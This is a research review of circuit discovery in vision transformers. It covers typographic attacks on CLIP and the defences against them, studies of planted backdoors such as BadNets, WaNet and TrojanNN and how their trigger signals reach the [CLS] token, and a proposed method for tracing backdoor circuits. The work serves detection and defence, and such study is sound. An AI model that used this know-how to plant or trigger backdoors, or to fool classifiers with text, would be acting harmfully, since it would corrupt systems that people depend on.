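ACDC's graph for a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 32,491 edges, because each head has separate query, key and value inputs. Vi-CD gives each attention layer a single input node that all its heads share, but keeps their outputs separate. The attention input in layer l can receive the original token vectors and the outputs of the 13 nodes in each earlier layer, so the attention inputs have Σ(1 + 13l) = 870 incoming edges in total.

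| Edges into | ACDC's graph | Vi-CD's graph |
|---|---|---|
| attention layers | 31,320 | 870 |
| MLP layers | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| the output | 157 | 157 |
| total | 32,491 | 2,041 |

Żukowska and colleagues don't give a total number of edges, but the count here uses the nine types they list, which run from the token vectors, heads and MLP layers to the attention inputs, MLP layers and output. They say that sharing reduces the number of edges by a factor of about the number of heads. This is true of edges into attention if each head starts with one input. If each head starts with three, sharing reduces those edges by a factor of 36 and the edges in the whole graph by a factor of 16. Their appendix also mentions a limit of 900 visited nodes per search, which should not have cut any search short because the reduced graph has only 170 nodes.

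In the smaller graph, an edge into layer 8's attention supplies all 12 heads or none of them, so the circuit can't show which head uses the information. It also can't show whether the information changes where a head attends or what it copies.

### The pruning rule

Vi-CD deletes edges one after another, as ACDC does, replacing each edge's value with the one from the inpainted image. It measures the damage by the target logit difference, the change in the model's raw score for the class under study, and deletes the edge permanently if the change is small enough. (The appendix states the rule the other way round, probably because of a slip or a different sign convention.)

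Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence for ACDC. Żukowska and colleagues prefer the target class's score because it relates directly to the classifier's decision, and they argue that most vision models have no fixed vocabulary over which to compare distributions. The vocabulary argument suits CLIP, which can work with any list of labels, but it is less convincing for an ImageNet classifier, which always chooses from the same 1,000 classes.

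The thresholds vary by class, from about 0.016 to 0.072 for the ImageNet classifier and from about 0.0005 to 0.001 for CLIP. The researchers chose them to give the smallest circuits that keep more than 80% of the model's performance. Anyone applying the method to a new behaviour would therefore need to tune the threshold first.

### Small circuits for ordinary classes

Żukowska and colleagues searched a ViT-B trained to classify ImageNet and an OpenCLIP model, an open version of CLIP. Both models have 12 layers with 12 heads each. CLIP learns from captioned pictures and classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class.

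On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits reached near-perfect accuracy on the target class with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total. EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path between the two inputs, was the strongest of the faster methods. Its circuits needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD's for comparable accuracy. EAP did little better on ViT-B than deleting edges at random. The ranking was similar on OpenCLIP. All the methods searched the same reduced graph, so sharing inputs doesn't explain Vi-CD's advantage.

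The main text describes a search over every ImageNet class, but the appendix lists thresholds for only 20, more than half of them animals. As in *Certified Circuits*, the accuracy score uses only images of the class in question, so it can't show whether a circuit distinguishes that class from others. To partly address this, the researchers merged the circuits for two classes and reported that the merged circuit could distinguish them without further training. They also searched directly for circuits that distinguish the two classes, and found that these shared most of their edges with the separate class circuits.

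Similar classes had similar circuits in OpenCLIP. The circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped much more with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, which was closest to the circuits for rifles. This suggests that the model reuses some of its connections for related objects.

However, the overlap between two circuits doesn't reliably show whether they work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to search for circuits that copy sequences in four frequency bands, in language models of five sizes. The circuits differed, but edges found for only one band were 81 to 97% as effective on other bands. Edges shared by at least three bands recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Testing whether the corgi and revolver circuits work differently would require swapping their distinctive edges and measuring the effect.

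### Different circuits from repeated searches

Żukowska and colleagues also searched for each class's circuit 20 times, using a different sample of 128 photographs for each search. Circuits for the same class had a Jaccard index of 0.6 to 0.8. In that range, two circuits of 200 edges each share 150 to 178 edges. Two random sets of that size would share about 20, with an index of 0.05.

About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the searches for a class. That third is presumably of the edges that appeared at least once, since a third of the whole graph would be much larger than a typical ViT-B circuit. Related classes shared more of these recurring edges.

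Edges leaving attention heads were the least stable. In both models, most edges from heads to later attention or MLP layers appeared in fewer than half of the searches, so a claim that a particular head carries a behaviour needs support from repeated searches. Stability rose steadily as the researchers increased the sample from 8 photographs to 128.

Żukowska and colleagues interpret the variation as redundancy, with several overlapping circuits able to do the same job. This is plausible because a search that deletes edges one by one keeps only one of two redundant heads, and a different sample can change which one it keeps. But the variation could also come from edges whose effects are close to the threshold. Restoring the edges that differ, or removing them all at once, would help distinguish these explanations.

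### Text as a trigger

A typographic attack exploits CLIP's ability to read. If someone writes "iPod" on a note and tapes it to an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as an iPod. Like a static trigger, the note is a visible pattern that pushes the model towards a chosen class, even though the object is still in view.

To find the circuit, Żukowska and colleagues use the unaltered photograph as the contrast input and the same photograph with a word added as the behaviour input. For an ordinary class, the unaltered photograph was the behaviour input. They don't need inpainting because the attack itself creates a matched pair, as a planted trigger does.

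They tested three ways of adding the text: one large word that does not cover the object, many small words spread over the picture, and words along the border, which they call bezel text. The effect depended greatly on the word. In large type, "orange" changed the model's answer to "orange" 56.5% of the time, while "projectile" never worked. They chose 13 words that worked well and searched for the circuits responsible for the effect.

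They then weakened the attack by steering, which means changing activations while the model runs. It involves two steps:

1. For each component that sends information along the circuit, run pairs of images with and without the text. Scale the activations to length 1, subtract the text-free one from the other, and average the differences. This gives a direction v for each of the 50 tokens (49 patches and [CLS]).
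2. When a new image arrives, measure how much of v is present in the component's output h, and subtract some of it:

c = (h · v) / (‖v‖² + ε)

h steered = h − α · max(0, c) · v

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero, and α sets the strength of the steering. For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0), then c is 3. With α = 1, the steered output is (0, 1), and with α = 0.5 it is (1.5, 1). The second number, which is unrelated to the text direction, stays the same. If c is negative, nothing changes.

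The next table gives the average results on ImageNet in per cent, before and after steering.

| | Large text | Small text | Bezel text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 39.1 → 2.8 | 39.4 → 1.6 | 39.5 → 3.1 |
| Recovered accuracy on attacked images | 34.7 → 50.0 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 |
| Accuracy on images without text | 57.0 → 55.8 | 57.1 → 55.7 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

Żukowska and colleagues report each result at the steering strength that reduces ASR by 90%, so the fall in ASR is not very informative by itself. The experiment instead measures how much accuracy the model loses on ordinary images at that strength. The loss was just over one percentage point for large and small text, but more than seven for bezel text. The researchers attribute the larger loss to the more intrusive change that bezel text makes to the picture.

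The starting values in the bezel and small-text columns are puzzling. The steering results start from an ASR of about 39% for all three kinds of text, but in a separate table of the attacks' strength, the 12 words with individual steering results average 67% as bezel text, 61% as small text and 39% as large text. The researchers may have derived the steering directions from all three kinds of text but tested them only on images with large text. If so, the greater loss for bezel text might reflect poor transfer to a different layout. Until someone clarifies this, only the large-text result is safe to use.

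Steering along the same number of random edges reduced accuracy by a similar amount but lowered the attack success rate (ASR) much less. When the random edges came only from outside the circuit, strong steering up to the middle layers sometimes raised the ASR. The circuit is therefore more specific to the attack than an arbitrary part of the model.

This control matters because steering random edges can also have a substantial effect. In another experiment, Żukowska and colleagues used circuits for weapons to stop CLIP from matching harmless pictures with captions that had a weapon's name inserted. Steering these circuits lowered the error rate from 11.7% to about 5%, but steering random edges also lowered it, to about 9%. So about 40% of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

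### Dyslexify and the heads that read

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, had already located the heads responsible for typographic attacks in CLIP, without searching for connections. They trained simple classifiers on the [CLS] state after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, whereas information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the model. Attention layers added the information about the word, and MLP layers tended to make it harder to detect, so the researchers considered only heads.

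They scored each head by how much of [CLS]'s attention to the image falls on text:

score = average over images of [ attention from [CLS] to text patches / attention from [CLS] to all patches ]

Dyslexify added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had little writing in them, so that the text's location was known. A few heads, all in the second half of the model, scored far above the rest. Dyslexify goes down this ranking and removes one head at a time by setting its contribution to [CLS] to zero. It skips a head if removing it does not improve accuracy on attacked images. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images would drop by a percentage point or more, or after ten skipped heads in a row.

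A separate test confirmed that the selected heads affect the attack. In these heads, making [CLS] attend more to itself and less to the patches weakened the attack, and doing the opposite strengthened it.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on images with added text, using 100 ImageNet classes. The blur column is for a much simpler defence that finds text with ordinary text-recognition software and blurs it. The last column gives the share of words the model recognised in a reading test before and after Dyslexify.

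| Model | Heads removed | No defence | Dyslexify | Blur | Reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

Accuracy on ordinary images from the same classes rose slightly in ViT-B and fell by less than one point in the other models. Blurring the text worked better in all five models and also left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Hufe and colleagues reply that blurring requires extra computation for every image and explains nothing about the model. Both points are fair, but a defender who only wants accurate labels would do better with blurring.

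Hufe and colleagues call the selected heads a circuit, but they tested only the effect of removing them, not whether they can produce the attack when the rest of the model is switched off. The selection rule could also miss a pair of redundant heads, because removing either one alone changes nothing and Dyslexify restores each head it skips.

Dyslexify found reading heads only in later layers, while Żukowska and colleagues could weaken the attack by steering early layers. These results are compatible because Dyslexify looked at information in [CLS], whereas steering also changes the patch tokens. The patch tokens that contain the text may represent the word well before any head moves it into [CLS]. Dyslexify does not change those tokens, so systems such as LLaVA, which pass CLIP's patch tokens to a language model, could still receive the written word.

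In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the reading heads without class labels. They trained a sparse dictionary to split each late head's output into features, then collected the images that activated each feature most. These images look alike for a head that recognises objects, but for a head that reads, they may have nothing in common except similar writing. Averaged over five CLIP models, suppressing the reading heads raised accuracy on RTA-100, a set of photographs with handwritten notes, from 55.1% to 69.9%. Dyslexify reached 66.1% in Liu, Ye and colleagues' comparison and 68.5% in Hufe and colleagues' published results, so the gain over it is fairly small on this dataset.

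Liu and colleagues also tried suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on text-free images. In the largest model, this cut the accuracy loss on ordinary images from 2.9 to 0.4 percentage points, though the defence became slightly weaker on average.

### How a typographic attack differs from a backdoor

Typographic attacks work on CLIP even when nobody has tampered with the model. Liu and colleagues trace the weakness to CLIP's ordinary training on pictures and captions, which rewards the model for reading text as well as recognising objects. The circuit behind the attack therefore also helps the model read, and removing it damages that ability. A planted backdoor has no legitimate use, so it could in principle be removed without harming the model's other abilities, provided that it doesn't share components with ordinary recognition.

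Another difference is that an attacker can change the class CLIP predicts by using a different word, so the reading heads have to convey which word is present. A typical backdoor always leads to the same target class, so its circuit only has to convey that the trigger is present, which might require fewer components. Backdoors also usually have a stronger effect. BadNets can reach an attack success rate of 99%, compared with 39% for the large words that Żukowska and colleagues selected. A stronger effect is easier to measure but makes saturated gradients more likely.

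Dyslexify's attention score requires text in a known part of the image. It could be adapted to a trigger such as a white square in the corner by counting attention to the square instead. It would not work for a distributed trigger such as WaNet's, which has no separate set of patches to count attention to. Vi-CD requires only a matched pair of images, so it could in principle search for the circuit behind either kind of trigger.

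## How does a backdoor signal travel through a vision transformer?

Researchers have studied planted backdoors in vision transformers mainly with attention maps and directions in the residual stream. These tools are coarser than circuit discovery and do not yield a circuit. Attention maps show which patches the model draws on in a triggered image, and residual stream directions show how the trigger changes the model's internal state from layer to layer. Together, they show roughly where the signal enters the model and when it reaches the [CLS] token.

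### Heatmaps that highlight the trigger

In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022), Subramanya, Saha and colleagues used GradRollout, which multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the predicted class's score, averages over the heads and combines the layers into one heatmap of the image. Their trigger was a 30-by-30-pixel patch pasted onto ImageNet photographs. In ViT-Base, the hottest part of the map tended to lie on the trigger.

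This suggested a simple defence of covering the hottest spot with a black square the size of the trigger and running the model again. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 61.4% to 16.4%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79.0% to 76.9%. The defence didn't help ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Its heatmaps missed the trigger, and the ASR rose from 34.8% to 37.2%.

Subramanya and colleagues trained only the final linear layer on the poisoned data and kept the rest of the model frozen, so poisoning could not have taught the attention heads to attend to the trigger patch. The heads must already have carried information about the patch into [CLS], and the final layer learned to treat that information as a sign of the target class.

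Attention may still make backdoor attacks easier. In a follow-up, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) replaced the attention layers of ViT-Small with layers that mix the patches in fixed proportions. The average attack success rate across three attacks fell from 50.9% to 37.4%. One possible reason is that an attention head can concentrate on a single striking patch, which fixed proportions don't allow. However, the modified model's accuracy on its ordinary task also fell, from 78.2% to 72.7%.

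### Why the maps help less with distributed triggers

A black square of 30 by 30 pixels covers less than 2% of a 224 by 224 image, so if a trigger changes every pixel, as WaNet's does, more than 98% of it remains. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls such triggers a substantially harder problem than patches because they leave only subtle traces in the pixels.

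Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, cut images into a grid and removed or shuffled the pieces. Removing a few pieces at random sharply reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets but had less effect on ReFool, an attack that lays a faint reflection over the whole image. Shuffling the pieces lowered accuracy on ordinary images a lot but ReFool's ASR only slightly, so the model can recognise this kind of trigger even when its parts are not in their usual places.

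Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, looked at individual heads. For each layer, they recorded how every head distributes the attention of [CLS] over the patches, and computed two scores:

- The overlap score is the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of two heads. It is high when all the heads attend to the same region.
- The spread score is the variance, across heads, of the entropy of these patterns. It is high when some heads focus narrowly while others attend to nearly everything.

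They flagged an image if a score exceeded its average on 128 ordinary images by more than three standard deviations. The table shows the share of triggered images that each score flagged on its own. False alarms stayed below 5%.

| Attack | Trigger | Overlap score | Spread score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | optimised patch | 100% | 80% |
| BadCLIP | optimised patch | 100% | 90% |
| TrojViT | several optimised patches | 90% | 44% |
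| BadVision | faint pattern over the whole image | 0% | 96% |

A conspicuous patch thus draws nearly all the attention heads to one place, while the faint pattern affects them unevenly. This unevenness may help the faint trigger work. When Huang and colleagues planted the BadVision backdoor again with a penalty on the spread score, its attack success rate fell from 99% to 35%, though this may be because the penalty made the backdoor harder to learn.

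The TrojViT result calls for the same caution as the heatmaps. That attack changes only the final classification layer, so the unusual attention comes from the optimised patches, not from altered heads. Attention weights also show only where a head reads, not what information it copies or whether any later component uses that information.

### The backdoor direction

Karayalçin and colleagues measured the model's internal state instead. They took images from the training set, made a triggered copy of each, and averaged the difference between the two copies' activations at layer l:

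rˡ = (1/N) Σ ( x_tˡ − xˡ )

Here x is an image, x_t is its triggered copy and N is the number of pairs. Whatever the two images share cancels out, which leaves the average effect of the trigger. The researchers computed one version of this vector from the [CLS] token alone, with 768 numbers in ViT-B/16, and another from all 197 tokens joined end to end, with 151,296 numbers.

They then tested in two ways whether the direction causes the backdoor behaviour. In the first, called steering, they added rˡ to the activations of untriggered test images and counted how many the model assigned to the target class. They also subtracted it from the activations of triggered images and counted how many returned to their true class.

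The second test was a permanent edit of the weights. They picked the layer at which the two steering scores together rose most over the layer before, and took its direction r̂. They then changed every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

If r̂ has length 1, the edited matrix can't write anything along it. Suppose r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and a head would normally write (2, 1). That output contains 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units of r̂. The edited head writes (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which contains none. Steering shifts every image's activations by the same amount at one layer, whereas the edit removes however much of r̂ is present at every layer. In ViT-B/16, the edit changes 25 matrices: the patch embedding and the output matrices of the 12 attention and 12 MLP layers.

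The models were ready-made ViT-B/16 classifiers from BackdoorBench for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data poisoned. The seven attacks were BadNets, TrojanNN, Blended, WaNet, SSBA, BPP and InputAware, which generates a different pattern for each image. Not every attack was available for every dataset, and Tiny-ImageNet had only three. The next table gives averages in per cent for the 33 models whose initial ASR was at least 90%.

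| | CIFAR-10 (12 models) | CIFAR-100 (13) | Tiny-ImageNet (8) | All 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR before the edit | 97.6 | 96.9 | 99.0 | 97.7 |
| ASR after the edit | 0.3 | 15.9 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Recovered accuracy before | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Recovered accuracy after | 84.6 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| Accuracy on untriggered images before | 95.4 | 78.6 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Accuracy on untriggered images after | 93.9 | 78.0 | 70.4 | 82.0 |

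Steering was less reliable. Adding the all-token vector sent 93.7% of untriggered images to the target class, nearly as many as the real trigger did, but subtracting it returned only 53.8% of triggered images to their true class. With the [CLS] vector, the figures were 67.6% and 21.3%. Karayalçin and colleagues didn't tune the steering strength, so better results may be possible.

The weight edit failed for one combination, Blended on CIFAR-100, which accounts for most of the remaining ASR. The researchers don't explain why. The trigger type alone can't be the reason, because the edit worked for Blended on CIFAR-10.

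### Did the edit remove the trigger or the target class?

A low ASR after the edit could mean that the model no longer detects the trigger, or that it has become less likely to choose the target class for any image. Overall accuracy hardly distinguishes the two, since the target class makes up only 1% of the CIFAR-100 test images.

The paper's appendix has figures that do. It doesn't define its recall score, but this is almost certainly the share of genuine target-class images that the model still recognises. The CIFAR-100 scores are all whole percentages, which fits this reading because the dataset has 100 test images per class. These are the results for the CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoned data, before and after the edit.

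| Attack | ASR | Recovered accuracy | Target-class recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7 → 0.0 | 18.7 → 80.7 | 91 → 70 |
| SSBA | 98.0 → 0.1 | 1.7 → 73.6 | 89 → 74 |
| Blended | 99.5 → 53.9 | 0.5 → 22.8 | 92 → 81 |
| BPP | 98.2 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 64.0 | 73 → 38 |
| WaNet | 75.8 → 0.0 | 18.8 → 69.8 | 75 → 14 |
| TrojanNN | 99.7 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 55.7 | 90 → 0 |

In the TrojanNN model, the edit stopped the model from predicting the target class, so the ASR had to be zero. Recovered accuracy would rise even if the model still detected the trigger, because many images would fall back to their second-best class, which is often the true one. The BadNets and SSBA results are much better evidence that the edit removed something specific to the trigger. The damage also varies between datasets, and in the Tiny-ImageNet model with 10% poisoned data, TrojanNN's recall fell only from 92 to 88.

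This ambiguity comes from the definition of rˡ. In late layers, a triggered image and its untriggered copy differ both in the trigger and in the class the model is about to predict, so the average difference includes both. A useful control would be to compute the direction that separates ordinary target-class images from all others, remove it instead of rˡ, and see whether the backdoor also disappears.

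### When the signal reaches [CLS]

Karayalçin and colleagues also repeated the steering at each layer. With static triggers, adding the all-token vector worked best in the earliest layers. They infer that the model has not yet moved information about the trigger between patches. Each patch holds its own piece of the pattern, and the model represents different pieces differently. With WaNet, BPP and InputAware, the same steering in the early layers produced a lower ASR than the trigger usually does.

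Part of this contrast arises because a vision transformer's first step is linear, so the average difference at that stage is the trigger minus the average of the pixels it replaces. Adding this vector is almost the same as pasting the trigger onto the image, and any working backdoor should respond to that. WaNet instead warps the image, so the change at each pixel depends on the image content there. Over many images, these changes largely cancel out and leave little to add. The early all-token results are therefore weak evidence about the model's internal workings.

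The [CLS] results are more informative, because [CLS] contains no information about the image until attention heads copy it there. Adding the [CLS] vector in the first layers generally had no effect. The ASR then rose sharply over two or three layers, at a depth that depended on the attack. For SSBA, this was around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. Distributed triggers (WaNet, SSBA and BPP) reached [CLS] earlier than static ones.

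Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the model can detect the small disturbances of a distributed trigger in each token separately, but needs position-dependent detectors for a static trigger. The shuffling experiment by Doan and colleagues is consistent with the first claim, but less so with the second. ReFool's reflection trigger still worked after shuffling disrupted its usual layout, even though it resembles the Blended trigger, which Karayalçin and colleagues count as static.

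The pattern seen in ViT-B/16 also held in two other architectures, though the check was limited to two attacks on one dataset. The researchers fine-tuned DeiT-S and Swin-S on Tiny-ImageNet with BadNets and WaNet triggers, using 10% poisoned data. Steering the [CLS] vector, or the average over all tokens in Swin-S, worked only in the last few layers for BadNets but from roughly the middle of the model for WaNet.

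### What adversarial perturbations do to the direction

An adversarial perturbation is a faint change to an image that makes a model misclassify it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to make one, repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most changes the model's answer. Karayalçin and colleagues limited the total change to 8/255 of the brightness range and compared the resulting shift in [CLS] with the backdoor direction.

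They first applied PGD to triggered images. For most backdoor attacks on CIFAR-100, between about a fifth and a third of these images returned to their true class. For TrojanNN, the paper reports 48% in one place, but its counts in another work out to 5%. The table covers the CIFAR-10 models with 10% poisoned data. It shows the cosine similarity between the shift in [CLS] and the backdoor direction for images that returned to their true class. A value of −1 would mean the perturbation pushes [CLS] in exactly the opposite direction to the trigger.

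| Layer | BadNets | TrojanNN | Blended | BPP | WaNet | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0.07 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.57 |
| 6 | −0.13 | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.56 | −0.73 | −0.64 |
| 8 | −0.16 | −0.54 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.83 | −0.88 |
| 10 | −0.85 | −0.81 | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.78 | −0.95 |

The opposition is already strong at layer 6 for the three distributed triggers. It develops later for the static triggers and is still weak at layer 8 for BadNets. This matches the order in which the triggers became effective in [CLS] under steering.

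SSBA's value at layer 4 isn't specific to undoing the trigger, because perturbing untriggered images gave −0.48 at the same layer. The high values at layer 10 are partly to be expected, because any change that moves the prediction away from the target class will oppose a direction that promotes that class. Images that ended up in a third class had similar values.

PGD can also set off a backdoor by accident. On the CIFAR-100 model with BPP and 10% poisoned data, 41% of untriggered images perturbed with PGD were classified as the target class. At layer 6, their shift had a similarity of 0.80 with the backdoor direction, compared with 0.23 for images classified as other classes. For BadNets, the similarity at that layer was about 0.05 in both groups. PGD is limited to faint changes, so it can imitate a faint trigger like BPP's but not a visible patch like the one BadNets uses.

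### What the direction leaves unknown

The direction describes the residual stream after a given layer, but not how it got that way. If the trigger signal reaches [CLS] by layer 6, one head in that layer may have copied it there, or dozens of heads in the first six layers may each have contributed a little. Both can produce the same vector and the same response to steering. The weight edit can't distinguish them either, because it changes all 25 matrices at once.

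The later part of the path is equally uncertain. Once the signal is in [CLS], some heads may attend differently, and some MLP layers may convert it into a higher score for the target class. Alternatively, the final classification layer may use the direction without this further processing. The direction alone is also not enough to determine whether the signal goes straight from the triggered patches to [CLS] or passes through other patches first.

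The edit used to remove the backdoor stops every component from writing along r̂, including any that use this direction to recognise genuine members of the target class, which may be why recall fell so far in some models. With a backdoor circuit, a defender could try cutting only the connections that carry the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest searching for such circuits in future work when the trigger is known: "it could be interesting to use automated interpretability tools to derive backdoor circuits". They cite ACDC as an example of these tools.

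## How would one trace a backdoor circuit in a vision transformer?

A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no study that traced a planted backdoor through the connections of a vision transformer, though one may exist. Karayalçin and colleagues mention the idea only as future work. The necessary parts are available, however. Anyone can download backdoored vision transformers, Vi-CD can search such a model edge by edge, and work on language models has shown which comparisons mislead. The design proposed here combines these parts, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

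### The closest existing studies

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, split CLIP's final representation of an image into a sum of contributions from individual patches, attention heads and MLP layers, then examined how backdoor attacks changed each contribution. Triggers confined to a small area of the image mainly affected attention heads, most of them in the last layer. Triggers spread over the whole image mainly affected MLP layers, several of them late in the model. Some heads in the last layer kept their ordinary roles, such as representing colour or location.

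A sum of this kind counts only what each component adds directly to the output. If a head in layer 5 detects the trigger and a head in layer 11 passes the information on, the sum attributes the effect to the head in layer 11. The affected components may therefore seem to lie later in the model than the layer that first detects the trigger. A search over connections could find the earlier steps.

*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) compares two classifiers built on CLIP ViT-L/14, one fine-tuned on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and the other on a version of the dataset poisoned with BadNets. The researchers used TEXTSPAN, an algorithm that describes in words which concepts an attention head captures. When the trigger was present, these concepts stayed largely the same in the unpoisoned model, but in the poisoned model they changed completely in some of the deeper heads, including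 head 15 in layer 20 and head 1 in layer 23. These heads are good candidates for a backdoor circuit, but a change in what a head represents doesn't show that the head helps to produce the target class.

### Choosing the model and the images

BackdoorBench's ViT-B/16 models for Tiny-ImageNet are a good place to start. With 10% of the training data poisoned, Karayalçin and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.8% for TrojanNN, 99.3% for SSBA and 99.5% for WaNet. TrojanNN uses a static trigger and the other two use distributed ones, all on the same dataset. The BadNets models for CIFAR-100 are less suitable because their ASR was only 39.5% with 1% poisoned data and 85.8% with 10%.

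The images come in pairs:

1. Take test images from many classes, leaving out the target class.
2. Add the trigger to a copy of each image. Crop and resize both versions identically, so that they differ only in the trigger.
3. Keep the pairs for which the model gives the untriggered image its true class and the triggered copy the target class.
4. Use 128 pairs for the search and set others aside for testing.

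The triggered copy of each image is the behaviour input and the untriggered copy is the contrast input, so the search needs no inpainting. Żukowska and colleagues' circuits were still becoming more stable at 128 images per search, so a larger set might be worth the extra time.

### The score

For each image, let m be the logit of the target class minus the logit of the true class. The effect of cutting an edge is then

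effect = (m triggered − m after the cut) / (m triggered − m untriggered)

Suppose m is 8 on the triggered image and −6 on its twin. If cutting one edge lowers m to 4.5, the effect is 3.5 / 14 = 0.25, so the edge accounts for a quarter of the trigger's effect in this test.

Subtracting the true class's logit from the target class's cancels changes that shift both equally. But the difference, m, rises by the same amount whether the trigger raises the target logit or lowers the true one. Recording the two logits separately shows which happened and takes no extra computation.

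The search should keep an edge if cutting it noticeably raises or lowers m. Cutting an edge that works against the backdoor raises m, so keeping only the edges that lower m when cut would miss it. In language models, ACDC recovered known circuits better with KL divergence than with logit difference, so it would be sensible to repeat the search with KL divergence and see which edges both searches keep.

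### Choosing the units and edges

Vi-CD's graph of a 12-layer ViT-B has 2,041 edges connecting the token vectors, 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and the output, few enough to test every one. A graph with only heads would be smaller but would leave out the MLP layers that He and colleagues found most affected by triggers covering the whole image.

Each edge in this graph carries the sender's output at all 197 tokens, so the first search can't show whether the signal is still in the patches or has already reached [CLS]. Once the search has found a circuit, the experimenter can patch each of its edges at one group of tokens at a time. For a static trigger, the useful groups are the patches that contain the trigger, the remaining patches, and [CLS]. A circuit of 204 edges then requires 612 further tests. A distributed trigger covers every patch, so the only groups are the patches and [CLS].

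### The search and its cost

EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path between the two inputs, can rank all the edges quickly. For a patch trigger, the images along this path contain a partly transparent trigger, which is a natural way to weaken it. WaNet's trigger is harder to weaken this way because blending a warped image with the original produces two overlapping images instead of a slightly warped one. The gradients may therefore be computed on images that have little to do with the attack.

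Gradient methods also did much worse than edge-by-edge patching on ViT-B in Żukowska and colleagues' tests, which is a more general reason to distrust the ranking. The search should therefore not discard edges based on the ranking, but it can use the ranking to choose the order in which to test them, for example by starting with the weakest edges into each node.

Testing every edge by patching is affordable at this scale:

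2,041 edges × 128 images = 261,248 forward passes

At an assumed 500 images a second, this takes about nine minutes. That is an upper limit for one search, excluding the passes needed to store activations, because deleting a branch removes the need to test the edges inside it. Ranking the edges with five gradient steps adds fewer than 1,000 forward passes and 640 backward passes. Testing only the 500 highest-ranked edges would reduce the patching to 64,000 passes, but this would save less than seven minutes and might miss an important edge.

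Discarding edges by rank makes more sense in ACDC's full graph, where every head has separate query, key and value inputs. Searching its 32,491 edges would take up to 4.2 million passes, or about 2.3 hours at the same speed. Żukowska and colleagues searched for each class's circuit 20 times. Repeating the search that often for one backdoor would take up to 5.2 million passes, even in the smaller graph.

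The ordinary search starts with the triggered image and replaces edges with their values from the twin. A second search should go the other way:

1. Start with every edge at its untriggered value, so that the model gives the true class.
2. Restore one edge to its triggered value.
3. If m hardly changes, leave the edge restored. Otherwise, switch it back and put it on a list.
4. Continue until the search has tested every edge.

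When this search ends, every edge that isn't on the list carries its triggered value, and the backdoor is still inactive unless many small effects have added up. Keeping the listed edges at their untriggered values is therefore enough to block the backdoor. If two heads are redundant, the list covers both, while the ordinary search keeps only one. It is best to report the two results separately, because the ordinary circuit can reproduce the backdoor, while the list shows what has to be cut to stop it.

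### Harmless patterns and other trigger positions

Even an unpoisoned model probably reacts to a white square in the corner of a photograph, because it is unusual. Some edges in the circuit may therefore respond to any odd square. To identify them, the experimenter can repeat the search with a harmless look-alike in the contrast image. The look-alike could be a square of the same size in another colour for BadNets, a different picture blended in at the same strength for Blended, or a different warp of similar size for WaNet. The Gaperon studies used fake Latin triggers for the same purpose.

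The look-alike must not activate the backdoor. If a grey square also produces the target class, it is a weaker version of the trigger, and using it as a contrast would hide part of the circuit.

Moving a static trigger can also show whether a circuit is tied to one position. If the attack success rate stays high when the square moves to another corner, a circuit that represents the trigger should work there too. A circuit that fails there probably describes how the model processes one particular group of patches. If the attack success rate collapses instead, the position is part of the trigger, and the moved square becomes a very good look-alike.

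Shifting the trigger even slightly changes how a vision transformer's patch grid divides it. A 30-by-30-pixel trigger can touch as few as four 16-by-16-pixel patches or as many as nine. Testing a few shifted versions would show whether the circuit depends on a particular division. The experimenter can't shift distributed triggers this way but can vary their strength.

### An unpoisoned model

Running each image with and without the trigger through an unpoisoned model shows how much of the reaction to the trigger occurs even without a backdoor. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* made this comparison for the concepts captured by attention heads, and the same comparison can be made for edges in the circuit.

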